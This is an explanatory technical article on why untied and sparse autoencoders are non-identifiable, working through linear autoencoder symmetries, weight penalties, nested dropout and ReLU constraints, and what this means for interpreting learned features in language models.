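# Non-identifiability in untied autoencoders and what it means for interpreting learned features

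## Autoencoders, dictionaries and what identifiability means

An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to reproduce its own input. Its encoder turns the input into a list of hidden values, called a code, and its decoder turns the code back into an approximation of the input. In an untied autoencoder, the encoder and decoder have separate weights. Many different settings of those weights can often reproduce the data equally well. Statisticians call a model non-identifiable when, as here, the data and the training objective do not single out one setting. This is harmless for data compression, where any setting that reconstructs well will do. It matters in interpretability research, the study of how trained neural networks work inside, because researchers use an autoencoder's weights and codes to list the "features" that a network represents, and two autoencoders that reconstruct the data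 equally well may give different lists.

### From an activation to its reconstruction

An activation x is a vector of N numbers from inside a neural network, for example the outputs of one layer of a language model as it processes one word. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) computes a code z with K entries from x, and a reconstruction x̂ from z:

z = σ(Ex + b)  and  x̂ = Dz

The encoder E is a K-by-N matrix, b is a vector of K biases, and the decoder D is an N-by-K matrix. Each of the K hidden units, or latents, has one row of E, one column of D and one entry of z. The row sets how strongly the latent responds to x. The column, called an atom, is what the latent adds to the reconstruction when it is active. The reconstruction is a weighted sum of atoms, so D is also called a dictionary. Most SAEs are overcomplete, meaning they have more atoms than input dimensions (K greater than N).

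The function σ produces zeros in the code. ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. TopK keeps the k largest numbers and sets the rest to zero, so that the code is k-sparse: it has at most k non-zero entries. The set of latents with non-zero entries is the code's support. ReLU alone guarantees no particular number of zeros, so researchers who use it add a penalty. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, a study of a one-layer language model at Anthropic, minimised the average over the data of

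‖x − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error, a squared distance. The L1 penalty ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values in the code, and λ sets its weight. Bricken and colleagues also fixed the length of every atom at one. Without that constraint, doubling an atom and halving its latent's activation would lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

As an example, let N = 2 and K = 3, with atoms d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (0.6, 0.8), and let the encoder rows be the same three vectors, with zero biases. The activation x = (1.2, 1.6) is exactly twice d₃. Its inner products with the rows are 1.2, 1.6 and 0.6 × 1.2 + 0.8 × 1.6 = 2.0. All three are positive, so ReLU leaves them unchanged and z = (1.2, 1.6, 2.0). The reconstruction is (2.4, 3.2), which is twice as long as it should be and has a squared error of 4. TopK with k = 1 keeps only the 2.0, so the code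 is (0, 0, 2) and the reconstruction is exact. Setting all three biases to −1.6 would also zero the first two latents under ReLU, but it would reduce latent 3 to 0.4 and shrink the reconstruction to a fifth of its proper length.

### Why interpretability researchers train them

A neural network is hard to interpret neuron by neuron because single neurons often respond to unrelated things. In the model Bricken and colleagues studied, one neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

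Under the linear representation hypothesis, a network represents each feature of its input as a direction in activation space, and an activation is the sum of the directions of the features present, each weighted by the feature's strength. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2026) writes the activation as x = D\*z\*, where D\* is a fixed matrix of feature directions and z\* is a non-negative vector of mostly zeros.

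Superposition is the further idea that networks store more features than they have dimensions, using directions that are only nearly perpendicular. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained a small network to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were dense, the network kept only the two most important. At 90% sparsity, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Overlapping directions interfere, but rare features seldom occur together, so the interference does little harm. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states the resulting case for SAEs as the hypothesis that dense activations are sparse combinations of a much larger set of meaningful directions.

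If both ideas are right, an SAE might recover D\* and z\* from activations alone. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe the goal as a canonical set of features that is unique, complete and atomic. Such a set may not exist. Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether models are really composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. Elhage and colleagues were not confident in any definition of "feature", but they observed that "cat" and "car" seem to be features, while "cat + car" and "cat − car" seem to be mixtures. Both pairs span the same plane, so preferring "cat" and "car" requires some other criterion, and sparsity is the usual candidate.

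### Tied and untied weights

Tied weights satisfy E = Dᵀ, so each latent's encoder row is its own atom, as in the worked example, while the biases stay free. Tying predates its use in interpretability. *Representation Learning* (2012), a survey, traces it to the single-layer autoencoders that researchers stacked to build deep networks, where they used it to restrict capacity. *Switched linear encoding with rectified linear autoencoders* (2013) adds that tying halves the number of weights and acts as an implicit orthonormality constraint on the dictionary. This is because a tied linear autoencoder reconstructs x as DDᵀx, which can equal x only if DDᵀ acts as the identity on the data.

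Bricken and colleagues left their weights untied and found that the trained encoder was not the transpose of the decoder. Three of their latents responded to different kinds of base64 text (a way of writing binary data as letters and digits). The atoms of these latents were close together, but their encoder rows were further apart, which helped keep text that activated one latent from also activating the others. We can make a similar change in the worked example by keeping the dictionary and changing the first two encoder rows to (1, −0.75) and (−4/3, 1), which are both perpendicular to d₃. The activation (1.2, 1.6) then gives the code (0, 0, 2) under plain ReLU, with no reconstruction error. The repair is partial, since the input (1, 0) still activates latent 3 at 0.6.

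Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, replicated the work on another one-layer model and gave a reason for the difference in a comment published with the original. An encoder row has to detect a feature while avoiding interference from similar ones, whereas an atom has to represent the feature's direction regardless of interference. Nanda measured a median cosine similarity of only 0.5 between encoder rows and their atoms (1 means the same direction). The gap varies between SAEs. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, report high alignment in SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, though they too treat a feature as a pair of vectors, one that reads from the network and one that writes to it.

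Tying is still used. *Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) combines it with TopK to make training more stable and features more coherent. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) describes tied initialisation, a weaker practice that is easily confused with tying. The two matrices start as transposes of each other but can diverge during training.

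Tying is not a natural option for some relatives of the SAE. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) defines a transcoder as a model that takes the input of an MLP sublayer (a block of neurons inside a language model) and approximates that sublayer's output. Its encoder rows lie in the input space and its atoms in the output space, so even where the two spaces have the same number of dimensions, there is no reason for a direction to mean the same thing in both. *Gemma Scope* (2024), a public collection of SAEs for Gemma 2, therefore dropped even tied initialisation for its transcoders. A crosscoder joins activations from several sources, such as several layers, and reconstructs all of them from one code.

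The choice of target affects what a dictionary recovers. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a test model in which the MLP output is, by construction, a sparse sum of known vectors. The average cosine similarity between these vectors and their nearest learned atoms was 52.6% higher for a transcoder than for an SAE trained on the same outputs.

### The definition of identifiability

In the standard textbook definition, which Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, take as their starting point, a parameter is identifiable if different values of it always give different probability distributions over the data. An autoencoder usually comes with a loss instead of a probability distribution, so they adapt the idea. Take all the parameter settings that minimise the expected loss, that is, the average loss over the whole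 data distribution and not over a finite sample. Choose a group H of transformations that count as harmless. The representation f is identifiable up to H if, for any two minimisers θ and θ′, some h in H gives

f_θ = h ∘ f_θ′

The representation is nearly identifiable if the two sides may differ by a small amount ε. Parameter settings with the same value of the training objective form an equivalence class. In practice, it matters how much the settings in the class with the best value differ from one another.

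Reordering and rescaling a dictionary's atoms are harmless changes. Let P be a permutation matrix and Λ a diagonal matrix with positive entries. Then D′ = DPΛ and z′ = Λ⁻¹Pᵀz give D′z′ = Dz for every input. The atoms appear in a different order and at different lengths, but their interpretation stays the same. Fixing the atoms at length one removes the rescaling. If codes can be negative, flipping the sign of both an atom and its activation is also harmless, but ReLU rules out negative codes.

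The usefulness of an identifiability result depends on H, the set of transformations it leaves undetermined. Nelson and colleagues prove near-identifiability for the internal representations of a broad class of networks, but only up to rotations, reflections and shifts. A rotation can turn "cat" and "car" into "cat + car" and "cat − car", up to scale, so the result helps with comparing the geometry of two networks but not with naming features.

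### The dictionary, the codes and the encoder weights

An SAE contains three things that the data may or may not determine, and they can come apart.

Even when the dictionary is fixed, the codes may not be unique. In the worked example, the activation (1.2, 1.6) equals both 2d₃ and 1.2d₁ + 1.6d₂. If the SAE may use two latents at a time, the codes (0, 0, 2) and (1.2, 1.6, 0) reconstruct it equally well. An L1 penalty would favor the first code, whose entries sum to 2 rather than 2.8, and a limit of k = 1 would rule out the second. The problem extends beyond this example. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) prove that there are dictionaries for which every continuous k-sparse encoder has an alternative that reconstructs just as accurately but, with positive probability, activates different latents.

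The codes constrain D more tightly than D constrains the codes. Once the codes are known for all the data, choosing D to minimise the squared error is ordinary linear regression, with the solution D = ⟨xzᵀ⟩⟨zzᵀ⟩⁻¹, where angle brackets denote averages over the data. The solution is unique whenever ⟨zzᵀ⟩ is invertible. It is not invertible if some latent never fires, or if two latents always fire in the same proportion.

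The encoder weights can remain undetermined even when the dictionary and the codes are both determined. If every activation is a positive multiple of one of the three atoms in the example, and σ is TopK with k = 1, the tied and tilted encoders produce identical codes on every input. The two encoders therefore cannot be distinguished by their codes or reconstructions on those data.

Claims about features can depend on the codes, the dictionary or the encoder weights. A description of a latent based on the texts that activate it depends on the codes. Steering, in which a researcher adds an atom to a network's activations to change its behaviour, depends on the dictionary. Liu and Deng compare encoder rows directly with a language model's token embeddings (the vectors that represent its vocabulary) to find out which tokens a latent responds to, and this kind of result requires the encoder weights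 themselves to be determined.

### Agreement between runs and recovery of the truth

The definition above compares minimisers with one another, which Nelson, Fumero and colleagues call statistical identifiability. Structural identifiability is the stronger property that every minimiser matches the hidden variables that generated the data, again up to H. The idea goes back in econometrics to at least 1950, when Tjalling Koopmans and Olav Reiersøl asked whether only one structure within a model could have generated an observed distribution.

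For an SAE, statistical identifiability means that any two optimal SAEs have the same dictionary and codes, up to harmless changes. Structural identifiability means that their dictionary and codes are D\* and z\*. Researchers can check agreement between runs on real activations by retraining with another random seed, but they can't compare a learned dictionary with D\* because nobody has D\* for a real language model. This is why *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* bases its formal definition on agreement between runs.

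Structural identifiability implies statistical identifiability. If h ∘ f and h′ ∘ f′ both equal the truth, then f = h⁻¹ ∘ h′ ∘ f′, and since H is a group, h⁻¹ ∘ h′ belongs to it. So if two optimal SAEs differ by more than a harmless change, at least one of them has not recovered D\*. The converse is false. Nelson and colleagues give the example of fitting a straight line to data from a curve. Under the usual conditions least squares has exactly one solution, so every analyst will find the same line, but that line is not the curve that produced the data.

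### Three problems that resemble non-identifiability

Two runs can end with different dictionaries because training stopped at a poor solution. Tang and colleagues construct a case with two perpendicular features, two latents and TopK with k = 1. Latent 1 fires for both features, with its decoder column halfway between them, and latent 2 is dead. While this firing pattern holds, changing only the encoder or only the decoder cannot lower the loss, so training can stall there. The loss is 1, but giving each feature its own latent would reduce it to 0. A better optimiser or a fresh start can fix this problem, but not non-identifiability, where different parameter settings have the same loss and optimisation has nothing left to improve.

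Too little data can also leave parameters undetermined. In the worked example, a sample containing only multiples of d₁ leaves the other two atoms undetermined, but more varied activations would determine them. Rare features can cause this problem even in large training sets. *An ANOVA Test for Parameter Estimability using Data Cloning* (2013), on models of dynamic systems, distinguishes "statistical estimability", which concerns whether a particular data set yields a single best value, from "structural identifiability", which concerns whether the correct model would have one under continuous, error-free observation. (Nelson and colleagues use "structural" in a different sense.) Non-identifiability as defined above remains even with infinite data.

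False assumptions produce the opposite symptom, agreement between runs. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, studied a tied SAE with one latent and data with two perpendicular features of length one, f₁ and f₂, where f₂ occurs only together with f₁. In one setting, f₁ appears alone with probability 0.3 and both appear with probability 0.1. The loss then has a single minimum, at which the latent is a mixture of the two features rather than the desired f₁.

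For an atom d of length one, with no sparsity penalty, the expected error is ⟨‖x‖²⟩ − dᵀCd, where C = ⟨xxᵀ⟩. In the coordinates of f₁ and f₂, C has rows (0.4, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.1). The error is smallest when d is the leading eigenvector of C, which points along f₁ + 0.30f₂. The error there is 0.070, compared with 0.100 for f₁ alone. Chanin and colleagues found that an L1 penalty did not remove the mixture. The mixture comes from assuming that one latent is enough for data with two features. Under that assumption, more data and better optimisation only locate the same wrong direction more precisely.

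## Linear autoencoders recover a subspace but not its axes

Non-identifiability is easiest to study in a linear autoencoder, because we can derive all of its optimal solutions algebraically. Without σ and the biases, the code is z = Ex and the reconstruction is x̂ = DEx. Suppose the data have mean zero and there are fewer latents than input dimensions (K < N), so the autoencoder has to compress.

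### The invertible-matrix symmetry

Let G be any invertible K-by-K matrix. Replace the encoder E by GE and the decoder D by DG⁻¹. The code changes from z to Gz, but the reconstruction is

(DG⁻¹)(GE)x = DEx

The factors G⁻¹ and G cancel, so every input keeps the same reconstruction. This holds for any data set, because the reconstruction depends on the weights only through the product DE. The K² entries of G can vary continuously, so the best solutions form a continuous surface with K² dimensions. With 100 latents, the weights can move in 10,000 independent directions without changing the loss. In the smallest case, with one input dimension and one latent, any two weights whose product is 1 reconstruct perfectly, so the solutions form a hyperbola.

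Baldi and Hornik (1989), in *Neural Networks and Principal Component Analysis*, pointed out this symmetry and proved which part of the solution is unique. Their result uses the covariance matrix C = ⟨xxᵀ⟩. Its eigenvectors are the principal directions of the data, and each eigenvalue is the variance of the data along its direction. Principal component analysis (PCA) is the method of finding these directions and ranking them by variance. If the variances are all different, every best solution has the form

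D = UA  and  E = A⁻¹Uᵀ

where the columns of U are the K principal directions with the largest variances and A is any invertible K-by-K matrix. The product DE = UUᵀ is the same for all of them. It projects each input perpendicularly onto the subspace that the K directions span, and the error is the sum of the variances left out.

Baldi and Hornik also proved that every other point where the gradient is zero is a saddle point, from which some change of weights lowers the loss. A linear autoencoder therefore has no poor local minima, so poor optimisation does not explain why its solutions differ. Baldi and Hornik expected A to look "random" after gradient descent. They suggested that this was why earlier simulations had not revealed the connection with PCA, and why the hidden units in those simulations had seemed to contribute equally. Hervé Bourlard and Yves Kamp had analysed the linear autoencoder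 a year earlier but had not described the rest of the loss surface.

### Two codes with the same error

Let x have three uncorrelated coordinates with variances 4, 1 and 0.25, and let the autoencoder have two latents. One best solution copies the first two coordinates. Its encoder rows and its atoms are both (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), its code is (x₁, x₂), and its reconstruction is (x₁, x₂, 0). The error is the variance of the missing coordinate, 0.25. (Keeping coordinates 1 and 3 instead would give an error of 1, at a saddle point.)

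Now apply G = [[1, 1], [0, 1]], a shear. The encoder rows become (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and the atoms become (1, 0, 0) and (−1, 1, 0). The code is (x₁ + x₂, x₂), and the reconstruction is

(x₁ + x₂)(1, 0, 0) + x₂(−1, 1, 0) = (x₁, x₂, 0)

The error is still 0.25. The covariance of the code, however, has changed from diag(4, 1) to [[5, 1], [1, 1]].

Someone interpreting the original code would conclude that the data contain two uncorrelated features, one with four times the variance of the other, while someone interpreting the sheared code would find two features with a correlation of 0.45. The codes also differ on individual inputs. For the input (1, −1, 0), latent 1 is 1 in the original code and 0 in the sheared one. The inputs (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) have perpendicular codes in the original, but their sheared codes are (1, 0) and (1, 1), which have a cosine similarity of 0.71.

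The shear also makes what a latent detects differ from what it adds to the reconstruction. Latent 1 keeps its atom but now responds to x₂ as well as x₁. Latent 2 still detects x₂ alone, but steering with its atom would lower x₁ while raising x₂. More generally, for any positive definite 2-by-2 matrix M, the choice G = M^½ diag(½, 1) gives a best solution whose code has covariance M, so the correlation between two latents of an unconstrained linear autoencoder is no evidence about the data.

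Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, studied this freedom in two-layer linear networks that map inputs to separate targets. These networks have no bottleneck, but the same G and G⁻¹ cancel between the layers. For a task in which the network learns the positions of items in a hierarchy, they chose weights that arranged the items' hidden codes in the shape of an elephant without changing the network's output on the training data. A linear decoder they fitted to one code soon failed as they moved through the set of equivalent solutions.

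Performance tests do not expose the difference. Braun and colleagues proved that neither error on new data nor robustness to input noise restricts the hidden codes to ones that reflect the task. Both depend on the product of the two weight matrices, not on how the network divides it between layers. They found similar freedom in a ReLU network trained on MNIST images of handwritten digits. They reshaped its hidden activations for 1,024 images into a picture of two elephants without changing its predicted class for any training image.

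### What tying the weights removes

Tied weights must satisfy E = Dᵀ both before and after the change. The new matrices are GE and DG⁻¹, so tying requires GE = (DG⁻¹)ᵀ = (G⁻¹)ᵀE. At a best solution the rows of E are linearly independent, so G = (G⁻¹)ᵀ, or GᵀG = I. G must therefore be orthogonal, which means it is a rotation, a reflection or a combination of the two. Tying rules out the shear in the example because latent 1 had the encoder row (1, 1, 0) but the atom (1, 0, 0), and tied weights require the two to be equal.

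The axes can still be rotated. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives the code ((x₁ + x₂)/√2, (x₂ − x₁)/√2), with encoder rows equal to the atoms and an error of 0.25. The code's covariance is [[2.5, −1.5], [−1.5, 2.5]], so the two latents have equal variances and a correlation of −0.6. This leaves K(K − 1)/2 free dimensions instead of K², which is one angle for two latents and 4,950 for 100.

Orthogonal matrices preserve lengths and angles, so the codes have the same lengths and the same angles between them in every tied solution. For instance, the inputs (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) always have perpendicular codes. These lengths and angles do not determine which directions to name as features, because rotating the code leaves them unchanged.

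### Equal and unequal weight penalties

A penalty on the size of the weights has almost the same effect as tying. Kunin, Bloom and colleagues (2019), in *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders*, came to this result through a puzzle. A 2018 paper by Elad Plaut had reported recovering the principal directions from a trained linear autoencoder, which the symmetry seemed to forbid. On reading the code, they saw that the training included L2 regularisation, a common practice that adds the following term to the reconstruction error:

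λ(‖E‖² + ‖D‖²)

Here ‖·‖² is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Plaut retracted the theorem after corresponding with them. The penalty had supplied an assumption that the theorem did not state.

The penalty breaks the symmetry because stretching the encoder requires shrinking the decoder, and an unequal split increases the sum of squared weights. In the example, this sum is 4 for both the original and rotated solutions, but 6 for the sheared one. Only orthogonal G keep the sum at its minimum.

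Kunin and colleagues proved a stronger statement, the Transpose Theorem: E = Dᵀ at every critical point of the penalised loss, saddle points included. Let M = (I − DE)C, the average product of the reconstruction residual with the input. Setting the two gradients to zero gives

DᵀM = λE  and  MEᵀ = λD

They show that M is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues. Transposing the second equation and subtracting it from the first then gives (E − Dᵀ)(M + λI) = 0. Since λ is positive, M + λI is invertible, so E = Dᵀ. The argument requires a separate penalty on each matrix, because a penalty on DE alone shrinks the reconstruction but still leaves E and D determined only up to an invertible matrix.

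The penalised solutions contain the principal directions, though not as individual atoms. At a minimum of the penalised loss, D = USOᵀ, where O is any orthogonal matrix and S is diagonal. A direction with variance σ² has the entry √(1 − λ/σ²) in S, and a direction with variance below λ drops out of the solution. With λ = 0.1 in the example, the entries are 0.987 and 0.949. After a rotation of 45 degrees, the atoms are (0.698, 0.671, 0) and (−0.698, 0.671, 0), neither of which is a principal direction. But DDᵀ = diag(0.975, 0.9, 0) for every choice of O, and its leading eigenvectors are the principal directions (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). These are also the left singular vectors of D, so a singular value decomposition recovers them. When Kunin and colleagues trained linear autoencoders with nine latents on MNIST, the decoder's left singular vectors matched the principal directions only when they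 penalised the encoder and decoder matrices separately.

The geometry of the hidden code depends on the penalty. Braun and colleagues found that robustness to noise in the weights restricts the code, whereas robustness to noise in the inputs does not. Robustness to weight noise favours solutions that minimise the size of the codes plus the size of the decoder weights. Among the best solutions in the example, this criterion selects a code with variances 2 and 1 along the principal directions, up to a rotation. Minimising the size of the encoder and decoder weights instead gives variances of 4 and 1.

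In *Regularized linear autoencoders recover the principal components, eventually*, Bao, Lucas and colleagues (2020) removed the remaining rotation by giving each latent its own penalty, with λ₁ < λ₂ < … < λ_K. The loss is then lowest when the direction with the most variance is assigned to the latent with the smallest penalty. They proved that, if λ_K is smaller than the smallest variance to be kept, every global minimum has the principal directions as its atoms, in order. The atoms' lengths are fixed, and only their signs are free.

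The "eventually" in their title refers to training time. With penalties of 0.1 and 0.2 in the example, the minimum loss is 0.8075, and rotating the axes by 45 degrees from that solution raises the loss by only about 2%, to 0.825. Gradient descent therefore finds the right subspace quickly but rotates the axes into place slowly. The speed of this rotation depends on the condition number, which is the ratio between the steepest and the flattest curvature at the minimum. Bao and colleagues showed that this ratio can increase quickly as latents are added. The training and validation losses barely change during the rotation, so two runs can have different axes and almost equal losses even when the objective has essentially one solution.

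In tests by Bao and colleagues on MNIST with 20 latents, equal penalties never aligned the atoms with the principal directions, while unequal penalties did so slowly. On synthetic data with 1,000 dimensions, unequal penalties did not reach even modest alignment within 50,000 passes through the data when the number of latents was large. Bao and colleagues achieved much faster alignment by adding a small rotation of both matrices to each gradient step. The rotation does not affect the reconstruction error, so in this method the preference for particular axes comes from the training rule, not the loss.

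### Nested dropout

Rippel, Gelbart and Adams (2014), in *Learning Ordered Representations with Nested Dropout*, had already found another way to break the symmetry. At each training step, nested dropout draws a number b at random and sets every latent after the first b to zero. Latent 1 is always present, whereas latent K contributes only when b = K. On average, the loss is

Σ_b p(b) ⟨‖x − D_b E_b x‖²⟩

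where p(b) is the probability of drawing b, D_b contains the first b atoms and E_b the first b encoder rows.

Suppose that b is 1 or 2 with equal probability in the running example. With both latents, all three solutions have an error of 0.25. With only the first latent, the error is 1.25 for the original solution, 2.25 for the sheared one and 2.75 for the rotated one. Their average errors are therefore 0.75, 1.25 and 1.5, respectively.

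The general case follows from Baldi and Hornik's result. Using the principal directions in order minimises every term of the sum, so if every b has a positive probability, any optimum of the sum must also minimise every term. The first b latents must then project onto the top b principal directions. Subtracting the projection for b − 1 from the projection for b shows that latent b must project onto the b-th direction. Its atom and its encoder row are therefore both multiples of that direction, and only their relative scale and sign are free. Rippel and colleagues proved that requiring perpendicular atoms of length one leaves the ordered principal directions as the only optimum, up to sign. Unlike a weight penalty, nested dropout does not increase reconstruction error, since each of its optima is also an optimum of the ordinary autoencoder.

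In *Eliminating the Invariance on the Loss Landscape of Linear Autoencoders*, Oftadeh, Shen and colleagues (2020) replaced the random draws with a plain sum of the K truncated errors. They proved that every local minimum of this loss is global and that the unwanted minima of the ordinary autoencoder become saddle points.

Training with nested dropout is also slow. Under the distribution that Rippel and colleagues used for one model with 100 latents, the last latent was included in about 0.003% of draws, so they froze each latent once it had converged and moved on to the next. Averaging the loss over the draws removes the randomness but does not solve the problem. Bao and colleagues found that the condition number of the averaged loss still grows at least as fast as (K − 1)². *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency* (Wang, Quach and colleagues, 2025) applies the same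 ordering idea to sparse autoencoders.

### Why the axes depend on an assumption

Unequal penalties and nested dropout both lead to the principal directions, but the reconstruction error is the same for any other axes in the subspace. These methods select the principal directions by also requiring that each latent in turn capture as much of the remaining variance as possible. This requirement does not determine the axes when variances are equal. If the first two variances in the example were both 4, every rotation of the first two axes would meet it equally well. Kanavati, Katsnith and Tsuneki (2023), in *σ-PCA*, compare the case of unequal variances to an ellipse, whose long and short axes can be found from its shape, and the case of equal variances to a circle, which looks the same after any rotation.

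Where the variances do differ, the principal directions are identifiable, but they need not be the directions that generated the data. Suppose that two independent sources s₁ and s₂, each with variance 1, produce the activation

x = s₁(1, 0) + s₂(0.6, 0.8)

The covariance matrix has rows (1.36, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.64). Its eigenvalues are 1.6 and 0.4, with eigenvectors along (2, 1) and (−1, 2). These eigenvectors point along the sum and the difference of the two source directions. If the sources were "cat" and "car", PCA would return "cat + car" and "car − cat" on every run.

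Independent component analysis (ICA) requires statistical independence instead of ordered variance. Kanavati and colleagues explain that it recovers the true sources up to order, sign and scale if they are independent and at most one is Gaussian. On these data, ICA would find (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) if the sources met these conditions. If both sources were Gaussian, ICA would fail, because rotation does not change the joint distribution of independent Gaussian variables with equal variances. PCA and ICA can thus give different axes for the same data, and both allow perfect reconstruction with two latents.

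The subspace, by contrast, is the same for every G. Two analysts with different optimal codes will therefore agree on the reconstruction of each input, on the error, and on which inputs get the same output because they differ only outside the subspace. The data determine this subspace only if the K-th variance is larger than the next one. The subspace also depends on measuring error by squared distance in the given units. If the third coordinate of the example were measured in units that tripled its values, its variance would be 2.25, and the best two-dimensional subspace would contain coordinates 1 and 3 instead of 1 and 2.

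## Solutions that become equivalent when the encoder is untied

In a linear autoencoder, any invertible matrix G can mix the code, because G⁻¹ in the decoder undoes the mixing. An SAE has the activation function σ between its two matrices, so the mixing cancels only if G passes through σ. For ReLU, the condition is

ReLU(Ga) = G ReLU(a)

for every vector a = Ex + b of pre-activations, the values that the encoder computes before σ acts. The shear [[1, 1], [0, 1]], which left the linear autoencoder's error unchanged, fails this test. It turns a = (1, −1) into (0, −1), which ReLU sets to (0, 0). Applying ReLU first gives (1, 0), and the shear leaves (1, 0) as it is.

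Testing the condition on two kinds of vector shows which matrices G satisfy it. Multiplying G by a vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere gives one column of G, and the condition requires that column to have no negative entries. A vector with 1 in position i, −1 in position j and zeros elsewhere requires every row of G to have a zero in position i or position j. Each row can therefore have only one positive entry, so G can reorder the latents and rescale them by positive factors, but it cannot mix them.

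The argument assumes that the data produce pre-activations with every combination of signs. If some combinations never occur, further changes become possible, and most of them require changing the encoder separately from the decoder.

### Reordering, rescaling and unused directions

The latents of any SAE, tied or untied, can be reordered without changing its output. Some of the SAEs in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) have 32,768 latents, and the number of possible orderings has more than 133,000 digits. Comparing two SAEs therefore requires first working out which latents correspond.

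Rescaling a latent gives a continuous family of equivalent solutions. For any positive s, multiplying the latent's encoder row and bias by s also multiplies its ReLU activation by s, and dividing its atom by s cancels that factor in the reconstruction. Tied weights rule this out because the row and the atom would have to change by the same factor.

Lengthening a latent's atom and shrinking its activations in proportion lowers an L1 penalty without changing the reconstruction. This works for every latent in every dictionary, so the penalty can get arbitrarily close to zero without any latent becoming inactive. The loss then has no minimum, and the penalty no longer favours sparse codes over dense ones.

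Fixing the length of every atom at one removes the symmetry. Bricken and colleagues first did this by resetting each atom's length after every update, but the reset discarded part of each step, so the gradients their optimiser recorded did not match the actual changes to the atoms. They then removed the part of each gradient parallel to its atom before the update, which lowered the loss slightly.

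Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) replaced the constraint with a different penalty,

λ Σᵢ zᵢ‖dᵢ‖

where ‖dᵢ‖ is the length of atom i. Rescaling multiplies zᵢ by s and divides ‖dᵢ‖ by s, so the penalty stays the same. The symmetry remains, but training gains nothing by exploiting it. After training, Anthropic converts the result to atoms of length one by multiplying each encoder row and bias by ‖dᵢ‖ and dividing the atom by it.

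*Gemma Scope* penalizes the number of active latents, regardless of the size of their activations. Its activation function, JumpReLU, sets a pre-activation to zero if it falls below a threshold learned for each latent. Rescaling a latent's threshold along with its encoder row leaves the count unchanged, so the penalty does not favor smaller activations. *Gemma Scope* still fixes its atoms at length one, which puts the activations of different latents on a common scale.

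Under TopK, latents cannot be rescaled independently, because TopK selects them by comparing their pre-activations. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, used TopK to set the number of active latents directly, without an L1 penalty. In the earlier three-atom example, the activation (1.2, 1.6) gave pre-activations of 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0, and TopK with k = 1 kept the third latent. Doubling the second encoder row and halving its atom changes the pre-activations to 1.2, 3.2 and 2.0. TopK now keeps the second latent, the reconstruction becomes (0, 1.6), and the squared error rises from 0 to 1.44. For this input, TopK would still have kept the third latent with any factor below 1.25, but varied data include inputs on which two latents have nearly equal pre-activations, so even a small rescaling can change which one TopK keeps. The only rescaling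 that preserves every possible ranking multiplies all the encoder rows by the same factor and divides all the atoms by it.

The encoder weights can also vary along any direction v that is perpendicular to every activation x. Since v · x = 0, adding a multiple of v to an encoder row changes no pre-activation. For example, Gao and colleagues subtract from each activation the mean of its entries, which makes every input perpendicular to v = (1, 1, …, 1). If the entries of the bias that their encoder subtracts from the input also have mean zero, any multiple of v can be added to each encoder row. Their largest SAE has 16 million latents, so its encoder then has at least 16 million degrees of freedom that do not affect its output.

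Training cannot determine these numbers. The gradient for an encoder row is a weighted sum of inputs and has no component along v, so plain gradient descent leaves the row's component along v at its random starting value. A penalty on the size of the weights would shrink it to zero, but Anthropic's 2024 training recipe, for example, has no such penalty. An atom is more constrained, because anything it adds along v is an error unless another atom cancels it. Tying each encoder row to its atom would therefore determine the row's component along v as well.

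Finally, a latent that never fires can have any atom, and any encoder row that keeps it silent, without changing the reconstruction. Gao and colleagues found that 7% of the latents in their largest SAE were dead, which is more than a million arbitrary atoms. Without steps to prevent dead latents, as many as 90% were dead in their experiments.

### Mixed features in non-negative data

Mixing becomes possible again when the pre-activations are never negative, because ReLU then does nothing. Suppose that the data fill the quarter of the plane where both coordinates are non-negative, and that an SAE has two latents with ReLU and no biases. (This family of solutions, and the family of encoder rows in the next subsection, are this reference's own derivations.) Let Z be any invertible 2-by-2 matrix without negative entries, and set

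E = Z  and  D = Z⁻¹

Every entry of Zx is non-negative, so z = ReLU(Zx) = Zx and the reconstruction is Z⁻¹Zx = x. The identity matrix gives one latent for each coordinate. The shear Z = [[1, 1], [0, 1]] gives the encoder rows (1, 1) and (0, 1) and the atoms (1, 0) and (−1, 1). For the input (2, 1), its code is (3, 1), and the reconstruction is

3(1, 0) + 1(−1, 1) = (2, 1)

There are no other exact solutions. If ReLU set a latent to zero throughout some region of the data, the reconstructions there would all lie on one line, and most would be wrong. An input's code is non-negative when the input lies between the two atoms, so the atoms must enclose all the data. One atom can point anywhere from the first axis downwards, and the other anywhere from the second axis to the left, as long as the angle between them stays below 180 degrees.

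Bricken and colleagues studied a similar case. They trained SAEs on the outputs of 512 ReLU neurons, whose activations are never negative, and their smallest SAE had exactly 512 latents. Without a sparsity penalty, any invertible non-negative 512-by-512 encoder matrix would have allowed perfect reconstruction. One such matrix is the identity, for which the "features" are just the neurons. Reconstruction error therefore could not favor learned features over neurons, so any such preference had to come from the penalty.

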